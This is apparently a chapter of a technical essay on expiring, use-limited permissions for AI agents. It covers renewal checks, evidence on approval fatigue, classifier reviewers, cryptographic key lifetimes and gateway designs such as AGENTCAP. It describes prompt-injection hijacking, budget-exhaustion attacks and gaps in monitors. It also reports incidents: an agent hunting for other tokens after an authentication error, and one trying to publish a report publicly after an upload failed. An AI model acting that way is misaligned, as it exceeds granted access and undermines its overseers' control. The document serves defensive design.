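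## Renewal and its cost

When the agent merging customer records has used its 500 edits, its client requests 500 more from the issuer. If the issuer always agrees, the agent can make any number of edits, and the limit only adds a message after every 500th. Likewise, a one-hour token gives access indefinitely if software refreshes it without any check. Expiry protects the records only if the issuer can refuse a renewal and has a way to tell when it should.

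### What the issuer learns at each renewal

Automatic renewal shows the issuer only that someone still has the refresh token and is trying to use it. Permissions expire if their client has stopped running, because nothing renews them. But a hijacked agent can keep renewing its permissions, because its requests look the same as any other agent's.

A policy check compares a renewal request with the issuer's records. Before granting 500 more edits, software can look up whether the user has withdrawn the permission, whether the merge is still open and how many edits the agent has made. An agent that has used 500 edits on a job estimated at 400 may have found extra duplicates or may be doing something else, so the issuer could refer that request to a person. The check takes a fraction of a second, but it covers only what someone has recorded, so it will pass even if a manager has decided to scrap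 the database and told nobody.

A person renewing the permission may know about the manager's decision or a customer's complaint about a wrong address. They can also open a few merged entries and judge whether the agent got them right. This takes minutes and works only if the person looks at the entries.

Each mistaken renewal gives the agent another full allowance. If the issuer grants *m* renewals after the permission should have ended,

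uses after that point ≤ (*m* + 1) × *n*.

Parakhin's bound of *n* is the case where *m* is zero. With three mistaken renewals, the agent in the example could make up to 2,000 edits.

### How often permissions need renewing

An agent that works continuously needs 1/*T* renewals an hour under a time limit of *T* hours, and *v*/*n* under a use limit of *n* uses, where *v* is its pace in uses per hour. The 60-minute limit requires one renewal an hour at any pace. At the full pace of 7,200 edits an hour, the 500-edit limit requires 7,200 / 500 = 14.4 renewals an hour, or one every 4 minutes 10 seconds. It requires none while the agent is idle.

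The number of renewals a job needs depends on the amount of work under a use limit and on how long the work takes under a time limit. A job of 20,000 edits needs 39 renewals under the 500-edit limit, however long it takes. Under the hourly limit, the same job needs two renewals if the agent works without a pause and 719 if the job takes 30 days.

One check for every *n* uses adds 1/*n* to the number of operations.

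| Limit | Renewals an hour at 120 edits a minute | Checks as a share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1 | 0.014% |
| *n* = 500 | 14.4 | 0.2% |
| *n* = 50 | 144 | 2% |
| *n* = 10 | 720 | 10% |

Even 720 checks an hour, one every five seconds, is a light load for a server. People are much slower. If the agent has to wait for a time *d* at each renewal, its average pace falls to

*n* / (*n*/*v* + *d*).

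With a five-minute wait, the agent averages about 55 edits a minute under the 500-edit limit and about nine under a 50-edit limit, compared with 120 without interruptions.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, which suggests roughly 40 actions. A permission that expired after 50 actions would therefore often last a whole session, while one that expired after ten would run out after about one instruction.

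### Do people read what they approve?

Coding agents that ask the user before every risky action are in effect asking to renew a single-use permission each time. Their use has produced good data on how people respond to these requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them.

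An experiment in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product that replaces human approval.

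Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Still, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

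Experienced users also switch approval off more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%, so some of them had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

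Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, nearly all because a participant approved them when asked. A group that reviewed every action individually blocked 20 percentage points more of the excessive actions. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why the rules did worse.

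The content of approval prompts matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command without its effect on the files. The paper's example is a request to run a setup script, which looks routine whatever code the script contains.

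These rates matter for renewal because an agent working at full pace with a limit of 500 edits would make 50 requests in about three and a half hours. If a reviewer has the same chance *q* of refusing each bad renewal, they will approve (1 − *q*)/*q* of them on average before refusing one. With a 17% chance of refusal, that is about five bad renewals, which allow some 2,400 edits. With a 5% chance, it is 19, which allow 9,500. Real reviewers might do worse, because a request for 500 more edits looks the same whether or not the agent has gone wrong.

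### What replaced the prompts

In several coding products, a second AI model now reviews actions in place of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

Claude Code first lets through actions that its rules already allow, such as reading files. A fast classifier then approves or flags the rest, and a slower one reasons about anything flagged. The classifiers receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a hijacked agent could use them to argue for its action, and it withholds tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them.

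Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, missing 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for instance because the user had approved a similar action earlier. An issuer that renews a permission because it was approved last time would make the same mistake.

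Approval rates alone are weak evidence of a review's quality, because a reviewer that refuses few requests is still useful if those are the harmful ones. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewing model in the Cursor code editor blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption for the user. OpenAI says that the reviewing model for its coding agent, Codex, approves around 99% of requests and stops for a person roughly 200 times less often than manual approval does. Both models approve about as often as Claude Code's users did.

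An issuer could use a similar classifier at renewal, giving it the user's instruction and the last 500 edits, and asking whether 500 more would fit the instruction. The published figures cover single actions, though, so they don't measure how well a model would judge a long run of small ones. A model that wrongly approves one renewal may also approve the next for the same reason, so repeated checks would help less than the calculation above assumes.

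### How long an approval lasts in current products

When products ask the user for permission, they also let the user choose how long the answer lasts. The table combines documentation from Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft with a test of five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026).

| Product | Choices |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell commands | Once, or permanently for that kind of command in that code repository |
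| Claude Code, file edits | Once, or until the session ends |
| GitHub Copilot's command-line tool | Once, or for the rest of the running session |
| VS Code, Microsoft's code editor | This session, this project, or always |
| Claude chatbot | "Needs approval", "Always allow" or "Blocked" |

None of these choices sets a time limit or allows a fixed number of uses greater than one. A user who is tired of approving a command each time has to allow it for at least a session, because there is no option to allow, say, 50 uses. Codex relies more on limiting where the agent can act than on limiting how long permissions last. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent works inside a sandbox, typically limited to the current project and without network access, and a separate policy determines when it must ask for approval.

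Permanent approvals build up. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code. Claude Code's auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed 21 systems and found only two that let anyone narrow an agent's permissions after granting them.

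A permission granted for one session can also remain usable after the user closes that session. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again when reopened. They also found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action by itself under the "Needs approval" setting, after inferring consent from the user's request.

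### When a permission runs out in mid-task

A refused or delayed renewal can leave two entries for the same customer half-merged, whether the permission expired by time or by use. Until someone renews it, employees will find both entries, with nothing to show which one to use.

The agent may also respond badly to the refusal. It might repeat the call, which wastes effort but changes nothing. In a more serious case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent got an authentication error partway through a task and began searching the system's settings for other tokens. If such a search succeeds, the expiry of a narrow permission has led the agent to a broader one. In another case, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

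Claude Code limits how often an agent can try again after a refusal. It returns each refusal to the agent with an instruction not to work around it. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it prompts the user, or ends the program if nobody is there to respond. Ending the program stops an agent that keeps trying, but it also abandons any half-finished work.

Someone can also use up a limit on purpose. Hostile text in a customer's record could lead the agent to make 500 pointless edits, which would stop the merge in just over four minutes. Parkinson and colleagues simulate a similar attack on their refilling budget, which holds at most 600 units and gains five a minute. A planted instruction makes a coding agent request access to one private repository after another. Each request increases the number of units needed for later ones, by an amount that halves every 30 minutes. The agent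 obtains eight repositories and has too few units left for a ninth. About ten minutes later the budget reaches zero, and the issuer withdraws access to all eight.

The attack ends there, but legitimate work also has to wait. In this design, the issuer grants a permission only if the budget has enough units for ten minutes of use. Fixing a failed software build uses 12 units a minute, so the agent needs 120 units, which take 24 minutes to accumulate from zero. After the attack, the same work would use more units a minute, making the wait longer. Parkinson and colleagues count this as a loss of availability, not safety, and suggest that an exhausted budget should itself prompt an investigation.

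### Remedies and what they give up

A warning before expiry lets the client request a renewal while the agent continues to work. To avoid a pause, the client must ask while the agent has at least *v* × *d* uses left, the number it will make during the wait. That is two edits for a one-second policy check, but 600 if a person takes five minutes to approve the request. An agent with a 500-edit permission would therefore have to slow down or pause before the person answered. Renewing early can also let a hijacked agent exceed the 500-edit limit. If the issuer grants 500 new edits while 100 remain, the agent can make 600 unless the new permission cancels the old one.

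A grace allowance lets the agent finish one transaction after the limit, such as the second edit of a pair. If a transaction needs at most *g* further uses, the maximum number of uses rises from *n* to *n* + *g*. The server must define each transaction in advance, because an agent that could decide might describe the whole merge as one. The server could instead reserve both edits before it allows the first, which keeps the limit exact but may leave one edit unused. Neither method works well when a transaction includes a long wait for an employee's answer, because the permission or reservation has to stay open during the wait.

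Batching combines several requests into one decision. In the attack that Parkinson and colleagues simulate, the owner receives a single request for 22 private repositories during a task meant only to summarise issues, which is much easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts. They recommend that the issuer write the explanation from its own records, since a hijacked agent would write a misleading one. Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject a plan because it is a poor solution and not because it is unsafe. The drawback of batching is that one careless approval covers the whole batch, so approving four blocks of 500 edits together is the same as setting the limit at 2,000.

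Unanswered requests also need a rule. Parkinson and colleagues let theirs lapse after 30 minutes, which keeps a forgotten request from taking effect much later. But under this rule, an agent that reaches its limit at midnight will do nothing until someone arrives in the morning.

A cap on the number of renewals limits the damage from careless approval. With at most *k* renewals, the agent cannot exceed (*k* + 1) × *n* uses, so three renewals of the 500-edit permission allow at most 2,000 edits. The cap also applies to a merge that is going well. If the region turns out to have 1,200 pairs of duplicates, the agent will stop after 1,000, and someone will have to authorize a new task to finish the rest.

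## Combining limits and setting their values

An issuer can put both a 60-minute limit and a 500-edit limit in one permission, which then expires at whichever limit the agent reaches first.

The bounds for the two limits then apply together. If the agent has made *k* edits and a time *r* has passed when the issuer revokes the permission without the server learning of it, then

uses after revocation ≤ min(*n* − *k*, *v* × (*T* − *r*)) ≤ min(*n*, *v* × *T*).

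The permission also stops working after *T* at the latest, even if the agent hasn't used it. At 120 edits a minute, the agent can make at most 500 further edits, compared with 7,200 under a time limit alone. At one edit an hour, it can make one, compared with 500 over nearly three weeks under a use limit alone.

Each check can also end the permission when the other fails. If an operator lets edits through while the shared counter is unreachable, the time limit still ends the permission within the hour. If a server's clock stops, the count still ends it after 500 edits.

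A permission with both a time limit and a use limit expires when either is reached, which can interrupt honest work. For example, it can expire during a long wait even if the agent has edits left. Combining limits therefore works best when the permission can be renewed quickly after a wait.

### Encryption keys that expire by time and by traffic

Encrypted connections, in which two machines agree on a key and replace it after a while, have used the same rule for decades. *Security Architecture for IP* (Kent and Seo, 2005) sets out the rules for IPsec, a family of standards for encrypting internet traffic. It requires software to support key lifetimes measured in seconds, in bytes, or in both at once, in which case the first to expire takes precedence. It also recommends two thresholds for each lifetime. The software starts to arrange a replacement key at the "soft" threshold and destroys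 the old key at the "hard" one.

The IPsec standards don't set values for these limits, so each product has its own defaults. strongSwan, an open-source IPsec program, replaces a key at a random moment between 54 and 60 minutes, and the key expires at 66 minutes, according to its documentation page *IKE and IPsec SA Renewal*. It also supports limits on bytes and packets, but they are off by default. O'Reilly's *Configuring the IPSec SA Lifetime* gives defaults of 3,600 seconds and 4,608,000 kilobytes for Cisco's network equipment. A connection that carries about ten megabits a second reaches both limits at about the same time. A connection a hundred times faster reaches the traffic limit after about 37 seconds.

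The standard for SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote machine, similarly recommends a new key after every hour or every gigabyte of data, according to Nokia's *Key re-exchange procedure*.

Donenfeld (2017) describes WireGuard, a newer program for encrypted connections. It tries to agree on a new key after 120 seconds and stops sending messages under the old one after 180 seconds. Both steps also have message limits, which in WireGuard's current code are 2⁶⁰ for trying to replace the key and 2⁶⁴ − 2¹³ − 1 for no longer sending under it.

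| System | Time limit | Traffic limit | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireGuard, new key | 120 seconds | 2⁶⁰ messages | Time, always |
| strongSwan, default | 60 minutes | None | Time |
| Cisco IPsec, default | 60 minutes | 4,608,000 kilobytes | Traffic, above about 10 megabits a second |
| SSH, recommended | 60 minutes | 1 gigabyte | Traffic, above about 2 megabits a second |

### Why each system uses the limits it does

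WireGuard replaces keys often for forward secrecy, so that someone who captures today's key can't use it to read yesterday's traffic. Donenfeld chose a short time limit because the longer a key stays in use, the more its theft reveals. According to WireGuard's overview, the program also schedules key exchanges by the clock because packets can get lost.

The message limit instead guards against the message counter overflowing if the clock check fails. Each message carries a number from this 64-bit counter, and the encryption is unsafe if the same number appears twice under one key. A connection would have to send almost ten quadrillion messages a second to reach 2⁶⁰ within two minutes, so the limit doesn't restrict use in practice.

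*IKEv2 Count Based SA Extension* (Migault, 2022), a now-expired proposal to the IETF, explains that an IPsec key can safely encrypt only so many bytes. A traffic limit caps that number directly, while a time limit works only if traffic stays below an assumed rate. Administrators still like time limits because they are predictable. Software that checks its keys every two seconds can tell in advance whether a key will expire before the next check. It can't tell whether a key will reach its byte limit by then, because a burst of traffic may carry the count far past the limit between two checks. If an agent's permission has a use limit, the server should therefore check the count on every call.

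A traffic limit can also go out of date. A change note in *ssh*, the Go programming language's SSH library, reports that modern hardware could reach the old limit of one gigabyte per key in about ten seconds. Setting up each new key takes three exchanges of messages, which is slow over long distances. The developers replaced the old limit with one that depends on the cipher. For AES, the most common cipher, the new limit is 2³² blocks, or about 69 gigabytes, which takes more than 11 minutes to reach at the same speed.

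One gigabyte was well below what the cipher could safely handle, so raising the limit did no harm. An issuer who sets an agent's use limit from last year's pace will face the same pressure to raise it when a faster model arrives. A limit based on the loss the company can accept doesn't need to change with the model.

Cryptography is a good precedent for the rule "whichever comes first", but its values for the time and usage limits don't transfer to agents. Two machines that share a key are both meant to keep the connection secure, and the traffic itself does no damage, whereas an agent's calls may themselves do the damage.

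It also shows how renewal can go wrong. When strongSwan replaces a key in the ordinary way, it doesn't recheck the other machine's certificate, so a connection can stay open after the certificate has expired or its issuer has revoked it. A separate procedure, reauthentication, repeats the check, but it is off by default and can briefly interrupt the connection.

### One-time passwords

The short codes that many services require at login are based on either a counter or a clock. In the counter-based standard, HOTP, the user's device and the server each keep a counter, and every new code uses the next number. The device doesn't need a clock, which suits a small token with a button. But if the user generates a code and never enters it, the code can stay valid until the server accepts a later one.

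In the clock-based standard, TOTP, both sides compute the code from the current time, normally in steps of 30 seconds. A copied code soon stops working, but the two clocks have to agree. TOTP also requires the server to limit each code to one use, because a thief who watches someone log in could otherwise reuse the code within the same 30 seconds.

### Tokens with a lifetime and a number of uses

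Some issuers already combine time and use limits. HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and keys for other software and issues tokens that grant access to them. In an example from HashiCorp's *Tokens*, an administrator creates a token that expires after one hour or two uses, whichever comes first.

The tutorial's example also shows what counts as a use. The first command only looks up the token's own details, including the number of uses left, but Vault deducts a use for it. The second command writes a value, and the third tries to read it back, which Vault rejects. An agent that checks its remaining uses before every call would get half as much work out of such a token.

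Vault also limits a token's total lifetime, including renewals. For example, a token might last 30 minutes at a time, and the client could renew it repeatedly until 24 hours after its creation. If nobody sets either figure, the token gets the system's maximum, 32 days by default. Administrators can also create "periodic" tokens, which have no maximum as long as the client renews them in time. HashiCorp recommends these for long-running services that can't handle getting a new token.

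When a client uses one token to create another, the second normally expires when the first does. A four-hour token created from a one-hour token lasts one hour. An administrator can exempt a token from this rule so that it keeps working after the token it was created from expires.

Payment systems for agents also combine a time limit with a use limit, but they measure use in money. Spark, a company that sells payment software, describes temporary signing keys for cryptocurrency wallets in *AI Agent Payment Authorization*. One example key lets an agent exchange up to $500 within 24 hours through one named service. The key stops working once the agent has exchanged $500 or 24 hours have passed. Other wallets add a maximum for each payment, such as $50 per call within a $500 daily limit, so that one bad purchase can't take the whole balance.

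### AGENTCAP: limits among other checks

AGENTCAP, the gateway that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao published in November 2026, puts an expiry time and a call budget into every token. The token also names the agent, the session, the action, the resource and a purpose from an approved list. Before issuing a token, AGENTCAP checks that the agent has completed any required earlier steps and doesn't hold a forbidden combination of permissions, and that sensitive inputs come from a trusted source.

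An agent can pass a token to a helper in the same session. The helper's token covers the same action and resource as the agent's. It can't have a larger budget or a later expiry, and it must allow fewer further handovers. In tests, AGENTCAP blocked all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or use it in another session. These rules compare each helper's token only with the token it came from, so limiting the combined use of several helpers still requires a shared count.

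AGENTCAP can also end permissions because of the agent's behaviour. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused or abnormal call multiplies the score by 0.7. After two such calls in a row the agent loses its write permissions, and after three it loses all permissions. A normal call raises the score by only 1% of the gap between it and 1. In the sample policy for a bank, sending money needs a score of at least 0.8, so one refused call would bar a new agent from payments until it had made 79 normal calls, which is strict for an honest mistake.

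Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the whole system with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the newer GPT-5.4. They used two public sets of attacks, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054), in which hostile text tries to redirect an agent.

| Test | Model | Successful attacks, without and with AGENTCAP | User's task completed under attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
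| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 69.9% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 69.9% |

When nobody attacked, AGENTCAP reduced the share of completed tasks by two to seven percentage points. Each check took less than a fifth of a millisecond. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AGENTCAP completed 75% of tasks under attack, compared with 60% for Progent, an earlier system whose rules a model writes at run time. Progent completed fewer because its rules often refused legitimate inputs that the model hadn't allowed for.

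These results are strong, but they provide little evidence about expiry, because an attack in these tests needs only a few calls and the agent makes them soon after reading the hostile text, when its permission is fresh. In the earlier comparison, a lifetime and a call budget alone let eight calls through, which also suggests that these limits do little to block attacks. Most of the blocking probably comes from the check on where inputs originated. The limits determine how much an attacker can do after getting past the other checks.

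That check depends on people labelling sources correctly. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used inputs or data fields that the policy had left out. Others only needed the agent to write a misleading reply, which no tool gateway can stop. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves before the tests and ran each condition once. They have not yet tested attackers who adapt to the system.

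### Charging for permissions by the minute

Parkinson and colleagues combine a time limit with a refilling budget that shrinks for every minute an agent holds extra permissions. In their design, called elastic least privilege, the agent starts with a small set of permissions that don't use the budget, and it can request more within bounds set by its owner.

The charge depends on three things:

cost per minute = *s* × Σ (*h* × *w*)

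The power *w* of each permission is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* is at least 1 and grows when the agent keeps asking for more. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The issuer then refuses the third, however much budget the agent has left. Each of the three still counts after its permission ends, because an agent that has read sensitive data still has it in its context.

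More powerful permissions also expire sooner. The maximum lease is 60 minutes divided by *w*, so the agent can hold read access for 60 minutes, write access for 20, and administrative access for less than seven. The agent can return any permission early to stop the charge.

In the worked example, a coding agent must repair a failed software build in a public repository. It has already read public comments, which count as untrusted text, so *s* is 1.5 and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Because the repository is public, write access gives the agent a way to send data out, which raises *s* to 3. Reading and writing together then use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

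1. At minute 40 the agent requests read access and looks for the fault. Six minutes cost 9 units.
2. At minute 46 it adds write access. The second request raises *h* slightly, so the rate is 14 units a minute instead of 12.
3. At minute 52 it has submitted the repair and returns both permissions. These six minutes cost 84 units, which brings the total to 93.

If the agent had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for the full 20 minutes, it would have used 20 × 12 = 240 units. Most of the difference comes from returning the permissions early. An agent that took both at minute 40 and returned them at minute 52 would use 144 units, so reading first reduces the total by only the remaining 51 units.

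The figures come from a short simulation with no AI model, and Parkinson and colleagues chose them to illustrate the design. Charging by the minute would work badly for the agent with the customer records if it kept its permission while waiting for an employee. To avoid that charge, it would have to return the permission before each wait and request it again afterwards, but repeated requests raise the price.

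The guarantee holds however the agent responds to the rates for access. Over any period, the agent's power multiplied by the minutes it holds that power can't exceed the starting balance plus the refill plus any extra credit from the owner. With a full balance of 600 units, a refill of 5 a minute and no extra credit, the agent has at most 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800 units in a day. That allows at most 650 minutes, or nearly 11 hours, of access that uses 12 units a minute.

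As Parkinson and colleagues point out, this bounds exposure but not harm. At 120 calls a minute, an agent could make 78,000 calls in those 650 minutes, and it could leak a file in the first few seconds. They recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. The bound also assumes that every route to the data passes through the issuer. Access through a tool with its own stored password would not count toward the limit.

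### Values for the customer-records agent

The issuer should base the time limit on the longest time the company can accept a stale permission. If that is one hour, the issuer sets the limit to 60 minutes, or to 55 if the server's clock may run five minutes slow. The issuer shouldn't add time for slow replies from employees, because the client can renew the permission when the reply arrives.

The use limit *n* should be high enough for normal work but low enough that *n* times the loss from one bad edit stays below what the company can afford to lose. The merge needs about 400 edits, and adding a 25% margin gives 500. If a wrong edit costs $10 to correct, 500 wrong edits cost $5,000. A company that can accept that loss can set *n* at 500.

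If the issuer can accept a loss of only $2,000, the two conditions conflict, and the loss limit should take priority. The issuer would then set *n* at 200 and check the work before granting each further block. The $10 figure should also be close to the worst case, because a hijacked agent can choose which records to damage.

Past merges are a better guide than guesswork to how many edits a merge normally needs. Parkinson and colleagues suggest replaying recorded runs to find settings under which ordinary tasks rarely need the owner's attention but a hijacked agent soon runs out of permission. If 95% of earlier merges of this size took fewer than 500 edits, a 500-edit limit would interrupt about one in 20.

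The task limit ends the permission when a new search finds no more duplicates in the region, or when an employee closes the merge.

### Why the count has to survive renewal

A permission for 500 edits or 60 minutes restricts an agent much less if software renews it every hour with a fresh allowance. The agent can then make 24 × 500 = 12,000 edits a day, 30 times as many as the merge needs. It could make even more if the issuer also grants new edits whenever the agent uses up its allowance early.

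If the company allowed only three renewals, a permission that limits both time and edits could end too early. An agent that spends a working day waiting for answers may need eight renewals because its time keeps running out, even though it has used hardly any of its edits. With only three, it would lose access after four hours with most of the merge undone.

A better rule treats the two kinds of expiry differently. When the time runs out, the issuer's software can check that the merge is still open and that nobody has withdrawn the permission, then grant another hour without adding any edits, so an agent with 380 left still has 380. When the edits run out, a person looks at a sample of the merged records before granting more. The agent can therefore make at most 500 edits in a day, instead of 12,000, unless a person agrees to more.

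The merge also needs total limits that no renewal can extend. The company might set them at 1,000 edits and 48 hours. The edit limit puts at most $10,000 at risk, even if the person who reviews the sample approves everything. If the region has more than 500 pairs of duplicates, the original estimate was badly wrong, and someone should open a new task with a new estimate. The time limit ends the permission if nobody closes the merge.

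| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 60 minutes | Longest acceptable stale permission |
| Use limit | 500 edits | 400 expected plus a quarter, and an acceptable loss of $5,000 |
| Task limit | No duplicates left, or an employee closes the merge | The reason for the permission has gone |
| Total across renewals | 1,000 edits and 48 hours | Acceptable loss of $10,000 if every review fails |
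| Irreversible actions | One use within 30 seconds, after a person approves | One call could do all the damage |

The last row covers actions such as permanently deleting the duplicate entries or writing to the customers. The other values work only if any helpers share the same counts and the database server counts changed records instead of calls.

### Which limit should bind first

For other permissions, the company can keep several limits but set all but one loosely enough that the remaining one normally ends the permission. Which limit that should be depends on what the permission allows and how the agent uses it.

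| Kind of permission | Limit that should bind first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible edits by a fast agent | Use limit | It caps the loss at any pace |
| A few calls a day, such as checking a mailbox | Time limit | Several hundred uses would last for months, and a thief could find the token meanwhile |
| Reading confidential records | Use limit, counted in records | Copying takes seconds, and the agent keeps what it has read |
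| Access to an extra file or system for one phase | Task limit | The need ends with the phase, however much time or use is left |
| Spending money | Limit on the total amount, with a maximum for each payment | A count of payments ignores their size |
| Permanent deletions, final payments and messages to customers | One use, soon after a person approves it | A single call can cause the whole loss |
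| Work without an end, such as nightly cleaning of records | Task limit for each night, with a total that only a person can raise | Each night's allowance is small, but automatic renewals add up |
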